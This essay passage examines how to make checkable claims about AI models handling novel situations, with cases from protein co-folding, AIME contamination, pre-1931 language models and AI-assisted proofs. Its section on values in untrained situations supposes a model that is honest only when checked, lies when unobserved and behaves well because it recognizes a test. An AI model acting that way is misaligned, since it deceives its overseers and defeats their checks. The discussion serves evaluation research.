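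A curve describes averages, so it may not be the best guide to a single prediction. The similarity score in Runs N' Poses can't be used for this, because calculating it requires the correct pose. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) instead looked at whether a model's 25 predictions for the same structure agree with one another. For each predicted pose, they take the distances to the three most similar other poses, count anything above 2 ångströms as 2, and divide by 2. The agreement score is one minus the average of these numbers across all the poses. A pose whose three closest neighbors lie at 0.2, 0.4 and 3 ångströms gets 0.1, 0.2 and 1, so it contributes 1 − 0.43 = 0.57.

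Across seven co-folding models, a correct prediction had a higher agreement score than an incorrect one 87 percent of the time. For the models' own confidence scores, the figure was 76 percent. Agreement also distinguished correct from incorrect predictions better than three measures of similarity to the training data, including the one that uses the right answer. In about three-quarters of cases, a model's 25 predictions were either all correct or all wrong. They differed by an average of 0.3 ångströms when all were correct and 3.1 ångströms when all were wrong.

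Agreement among a model's repeated outputs helps somebody decide whether to trust a prediction, but it doesn't measure novelty. A model can also produce the same wrong pose 25 times, for instance by repeating one it has memorized.

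## How to state and test a claim about new situations

Anyone who plots accuracy against distance must first choose a body of data and a way to measure distance from it. People who describe novelty only in words often skip these choices, so "the model handles novel math problems" could describe either a lookup program that still works when a problem contains an extra comma or a system that settles open conjectures.

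### The parts of a checkable claim

Other people can check a claim about new situations if it includes five things: the reference corpus, what is supposed to be new (the question, the answer or the method), the rule for treating two situations as equivalent, the measure of distance, and the range of distances over which performance was observed.

Suppose a model has trained on several dozen word problems like the one about Ann's apples, each solved by one multiplication, and somebody has tested it on 400 others. The tester might make these choices:

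| Part of the claim | Choice |
|---|---|
| Reference corpus | The several dozen training problems |
| What is new | The method of solution |
| Equivalence rule | Ignore wording, story and numbers |
| Measure of distance | Number of operations beyond one multiplication |
| Range observed | Zero or one further operation |

The claim "The model handles novel math problems" then becomes: "We compared the test problems with these training problems, ignoring differences in wording, story and numbers. The model solved 92 percent of 200 problems that need one multiplication and 61 percent of 200 that need one further operation. We didn't test longer problems or problems that redefine a word."

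Items 1 to 4 of the apple problems are at distance 0, and item 5, in which Ann eats two apples, is at distance 1. Item 6 would also be at distance 1, because its new meaning of "times" amounts to an addition and a doubling. The measure doesn't count the change of meaning, so the claim has to exclude redefined words separately.

A second tester could now prove the claim wrong. With 200 problems per test, two scores near 61 percent should differ by more than about 10 points only one time in twenty, so a score of 45 percent on a fresh set would be good evidence against it. The reported score also depends on the rule for what counts as new. Under the meaning rule, problems with different numbers count as new, so if none of the 400 test problems repeats a training problem, all of them are new and the same results become a score of 76.5 percent on new problems.

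The method can be new or familiar regardless of whether the question and answer are new. Item 3 changes only the numbers, so its question and answer are new but its method is familiar. Item 5 also needs a partly new method.

### Removing data, adding controls and writing new questions

A developer can remove the training items closest to a test item, retrain the model and see whether accuracy falls. This tests directly whether those items contributed, but the result depends on what the developer removes. In the CLIP experiments, removing the most similar images lowered accuracy only a little, while removing whole styles lowered it a lot. Each choice of what to remove requires another training run, which is very expensive for a large model.

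Control benchmarks require fewer resources and can expose shallow generalization. But if a gain also appears on the control, both tests may be close to the training data.

Testers can also use questions written after training ended. These can't be in the training data, but close variants can. The 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 15 problems in each sitting, became a popular test of language models because its problems were new. Leech reports in *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data* that at least 3 of the 15 had close variants online when the students sat the exam.

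The first problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 has to divide 56. That leaves 28 and 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. A nearly identical problem was already on Quora, a question-and-answer site. A model that remembered a solution to it would have had little left to do.

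Three problems are worth 20 points out of 100, so the variants can't explain a very high score by themselves. If a model solves 12 problems, including those three, it still solves 9 of the other 12, or 75 percent instead of 80. But there may be variants nobody found. lemmata (2025), in *ai did well on the 2025 aime*, points out that the best models did about as well on the 2025 exam as on the 2024 one, which eases the worry about contamination. The 2024 problems had been online for a year, so models that relied on recalling particular problems should have done better on those.

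This is reassuring about exact copies, but both exams could resemble older problems equally closely. Also, with only fifteen problems, a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 25 points, and asking each question four times, as the testers did, doesn't add any problems.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can train a model only on text from before some date and ask it about later discoveries, so they don't have to wait for new questions. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test for artificial general intelligence. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

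Several such models exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design trained on text from the web. The older-text model did worse on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Scanning errors probably explain part of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on scanned text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

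Levine and colleagues' own model, talkie, contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, although they describe such models as free of contamination by construction. Later information can get into the training data because old books can have modern introductions and archives record some dates wrongly. The researchers had filtered out documents with anachronistic n-grams, but some later text evidently remained. They also used current Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which introduced some modern influence.

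They then gave a series of models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a small share of the problems, and larger models solved more. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to an example. In the best case, the question included a function that shifts letters five places forward, and talkie wrote the function that shifts them back by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

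The distance of this answer depends on the reference corpus. Relative to the pre-1931 text, a working Python program is about as new as an output can be. Relative to that text and the examples in the question, it differs from something the model had just read by one character. A claim about a language model therefore has to include the contents of the prompt in the reference corpus. (The one-character change still took some grasp of what it means to undo an operation.)

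Attempts to have models rediscover modern physics have mostly failed so far. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Given the observations behind the photoelectric effect, it once produced an answer suggesting that light breaks up into many separate pulses, an idea close to Einstein's light quanta. More often it imitated the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

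A model may fail in this way only because it is weak. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the best models of 2026. If that model failed, we would learn little about what the best current designs could do with the same knowledge.

A success would also need interpretation. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A cut-off in 1905 would put the same theory farther from the training data. The people running the test also know the answer and can reveal it in their hints. Hla's prompts included the elevator thought experiment that had helped Einstein. A good report would therefore give the cut-off date, the prompts and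 the number of attempts.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models could do the deductive work of general relativity if given Einstein's premises, but couldn't arrive at the premises. Zahavy attributes this to the structure of the models and reasons that data were too scarce in 1915 for Einstein to find the theory by generalizing from observations. This argument is a good reason to test separately whether a model can propose premises and whether it can deduce their consequences. It doesn't establish that a language model can't propose the premises, since a model could also combine or alter premises it has read, much as Einstein drew on earlier physics.

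### When the training data are secret

Most people who make or read claims about leading models can't search the training data, but they can name a public corpus and report how far the test items are from it. A close match in a large public corpus makes it likely that the model has seen something similar. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the model may have seen one in licensed books, private data or synthetic problems. Unlike "the model has never seen this", the claim "we found no close variant in this web crawl" can be checked by repeating the search.

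Outsiders can also control how problems differ from each other, even if they don't know how far any problem is from the training data. They could write 200 problems with one operation, add a second operation to each, and measure how much the model's score drops. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, they could compare common and rare versions of the same task, as the shift cipher tests do.

Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on it, but they may still train on equivalent problems. Leech expects that this is already likely for short tasks. One of his proposals makes use of developers' demand for training data. Researchers would generate new problems, publish half, wait until a model has trained on the published half, and then test it on the private half. They would check whether the model had trained on the published half using membership inference, a statistical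 test for whether particular texts were in the training data.

Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on both halves. Its successor scores 75 percent on the published half and 65 percent on the private half, and gains 5 points on a control benchmark. Knowing the particular problems accounts for about 10 points of the improvement on the published half, practice on that kind of problem for another 10, and general improvement for 5. This breakdown assumes that general improvement raises scores on both benchmarks equally, which is doubtful. Membership inference is also unreliable. The developers could settle the matter more easily by running the search on their own data and publishing the distances.

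### The unit distance problem

Mathematics has unusually clear cases of new answers. In the unit distance problem, a suitably scaled square grid of n points has about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at distance one, where c is a constant. The extra exponent, c/log log n, shrinks toward 0 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a positive number that stays fixed as n grows. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10^−38.

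Experts had studied the problem for 80 years and mostly believed the opposite, so the answer wasn't in the training data in any useful sense. For a famous problem, that history is much stronger evidence that the answer is new than a failed literature search would be for an obscure problem.

It is harder to judge how far the method is from known ones. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He kept this number system fixed and used more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through an endless sequence of larger number systems, called a class field tower. Mathematicians already knew how to build such towers and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Another step in the method resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Letting the number systems grow without limit was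 new in this setting.

*Automation Without Understanding* (2026) emphasizes that this machinery came from a part of mathematics built for quite different purposes, and that the model wasn't designed specially for mathematics. But the starting point was familiar. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* begins with Erdős's own construction and looks for a loophole in the conjecture. (It is a rewritten summary, so it isn't a complete record of how the model got there.)

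Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who contributed to the *Remarks*, describes a measure that could grade the distance of a proof from what experts know. His group thinks of a proof's difficulty as the length of the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. An expert could always guess a hint of k bits by trying all the possibilities, so they consider something like

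2^k + t,

where t is the time needed to finish the proof once the hint is known. For a 3-bit hint the first term is 8, and for a 30-bit hint it is about a billion.

"Look for a counterexample" would be a one-bit hint, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers thinks it should count for more here because hardly anyone expected a counterexample. A later hint might be to try a sequence of growing number systems while keeping the primes small. He guesses that the series of hints would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related distance problem, but he calls this wild speculation. The measure also depends on which experts receive the hints, so the experts serve as the reference corpus.

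His colleagues' comments are compatible with the construction being close to known methods, though they differ in emphasis. Thomas Bloom calls it a natural but highly non-trivial generalization of Erdős's construction. To find it, he writes, a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. All but the last of these conditions concern how people chose to spend their time rather than what they knew, so 80 years without a solution don't by themselves show that the method was far from known ones.

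Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they later did on the model's solution. But without the model's result, they had no particular reason to look. Arul Shankar sees original and ingenious ideas in the proof. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried to build a counterexample himself using number systems of limited size, warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. Will Sawin argues that this one wasn't, because generalizing Erdős's construction in the natural way to any fixed larger number system gives no improvement, so nothing suggests that a sequence of such systems would help.

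According to 张, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan takes a middle position. He calls the result real conceptual progress that introduced some small new abstractions, but says it still combined ideas from the literature.

Other systems have since reached related constructions. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system running Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access arrived at the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* discusses another construction, by Anthropic's Mythos, and shows that adding class field towers to it recovers the full strength of the first result. This suggests that several models can find the method. But the Gemini run came after OpenAI's announcement, so the people who chose the problem already knew it had a solution of this kind.

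A careful claim might read: "Relative to the mathematics published by May 2026, the theorem was new. The proof combined published tools in a way that nobody had published for this problem, and one expert guesses that a short series of hints would have led other experts to it." Wood points out that the result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong, and Daniel Litt notes that the best autonomous work has come from running models through whole lists of problems. The example describes one success, so a claim about how well a model solves open problems would also have to state how many problems the model tried.

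Gowers expected the comparison with harder proofs to become outdated quickly. In May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians couldn't dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The conjecture is that if such a map never sends two points that are very close together to the same point, it never sends any two points to the same point. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

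Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in minutes, because the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. Terence Tao explains why blind search was unlikely to find it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. For general polynomials of the same degree, roughly 1,300 separate quantities would have to cancel, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients.

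Tao then builds the map from familiar parts. A cubic polynomial such as (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) factors into a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, depending on which factor stands alone, so multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic. If the roots are distinct, you can still tell which factor is which after changing the cubic slightly, so multiplication sends nearby pairs to different cubics. The difficult part is reducing this construction to three variables while keeping both properties. Tao does so with a short calculation, but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works.

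So the answer was new but used known ingredients, as with unit distances. But Tao's explanation came afterward, and it shows only that a short route from known mathematics exists, not that Fable took it. Estimating the length of the hints from a finished explanation would probably make the discovery look closer to known mathematics than it was.

In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. That reply is consistent with the answer being absent from the training data, but a model can also fail to recall something it was trained on. The fact that no mathematician knew of a counterexample either is better evidence that the answer was absent.

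### Values in untrained situations

Developers train language models to be honest and to accept human oversight, and hope that this behavior carries over to situations that training didn't include. The claim "the model's honesty generalizes out of distribution" is as vague as the claim about math, because it covers both a chat about an unfamiliar hobby and a chance to escape human control unnoticed. Good behavior in the first is very little evidence of good behavior in the second, so dividing situations into in- and out-of-distribution is too coarse for the cases that matter most.

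Suppose every training episode involves a payment of between 10 and 1,000 dollars and a person who checks the result. A new episode with a payment of 500 dollars and a check is within the range of the training examples, while one with a payment of a million dollars is outside it. An episode with a payment of 500 dollars and no check differs from the examples only in lacking the check, but that difference may determine whether the model lies. "Be honest" and "be honest when somebody could find out" lead to the same behavior in every training episode, so even a perfect score on held-out episodes of the same kind can't show which of the two the model learned.

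The equivalence rule must specify the differences that shouldn't matter to honesty, such as the subject or the language, and the measure of novelty must capture those that might, such as the stakes and the chance of discovery. A checkable claim could read: "After training on episodes in which a person checked every result, the model reported its own mistakes in 97 percent of 500 simulated tasks with no check and stakes of up to 1,000 dollars."

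Developers can narrow the gaps by training on more kinds of decisions and more varied settings. But once they train on a kind of decision, success on it no longer tests whether values carry over to untrained kinds, so they have to keep some kinds out of training entirely and use them for testing. Extreme scenarios also tend to look invented. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, the result applies only to situations that look like tests. Broader training on invented scenarios could make this problem worse.

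People can check a proposed counterexample to a mathematical claim before they rely on it, but nobody can safely give a model real power over a country to see what it does. The observed distances will therefore fall well short of some situations people worry about, and any claim about those situations is an extrapolation.

### Training on everything

A task's distance from the training data might stop mattering if developers add every common task to that data. Leech gives two possible explanations for rising scores. Models may be generalizing farther, or the training data may be growing so that more tasks lie close to it. A user whose tasks are all common has little reason to care which explanation is right, because accuracy on a random sample of those tasks is enough to judge the model by.

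A model's test score can rise because the model got better at unfamiliar tasks or because new training data made more of the test familiar. These two explanations lead to different predictions for people who use the model on other tasks. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of familiar tasks and 40 percent of unfamiliar ones. If new training data raise the familiar share of a test from 60 to 90 percent, the average score rises from 70 to 85 percent, even if the model is no better at unfamiliar tasks. For someone who works only on unfamiliar tasks, the model still solves 40 percent. This is roughly what happened with the protein model Boltz-2.

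Adding training data can bring test cases closer to the training set, but it can also improve accuracy at a given distance. For example, small models learned to use a known word in new commands after training on dozens of other verbs. An average score can't distinguish these two effects, so developers who add tasks to the training data have more reason to report accuracy by distance.

Covering all common tasks is also hard, because people combine tasks, and a thousand basic tasks can form about 166 million different sets of three. A list of common tasks also goes out of date whenever a law or software changes. A model can handle many combinations that were not in its training data, but how many depends on how well it generalizes.

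The objection is strongest where the combinations themselves are valuable. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, was a new combination of published tools. If training data cover enough methods, a model may make important discoveries without going far beyond any of them. We therefore shouldn't dismiss a result for being close to known methods, though we have reason to doubt that the same model will do as well on a problem far from all of them.
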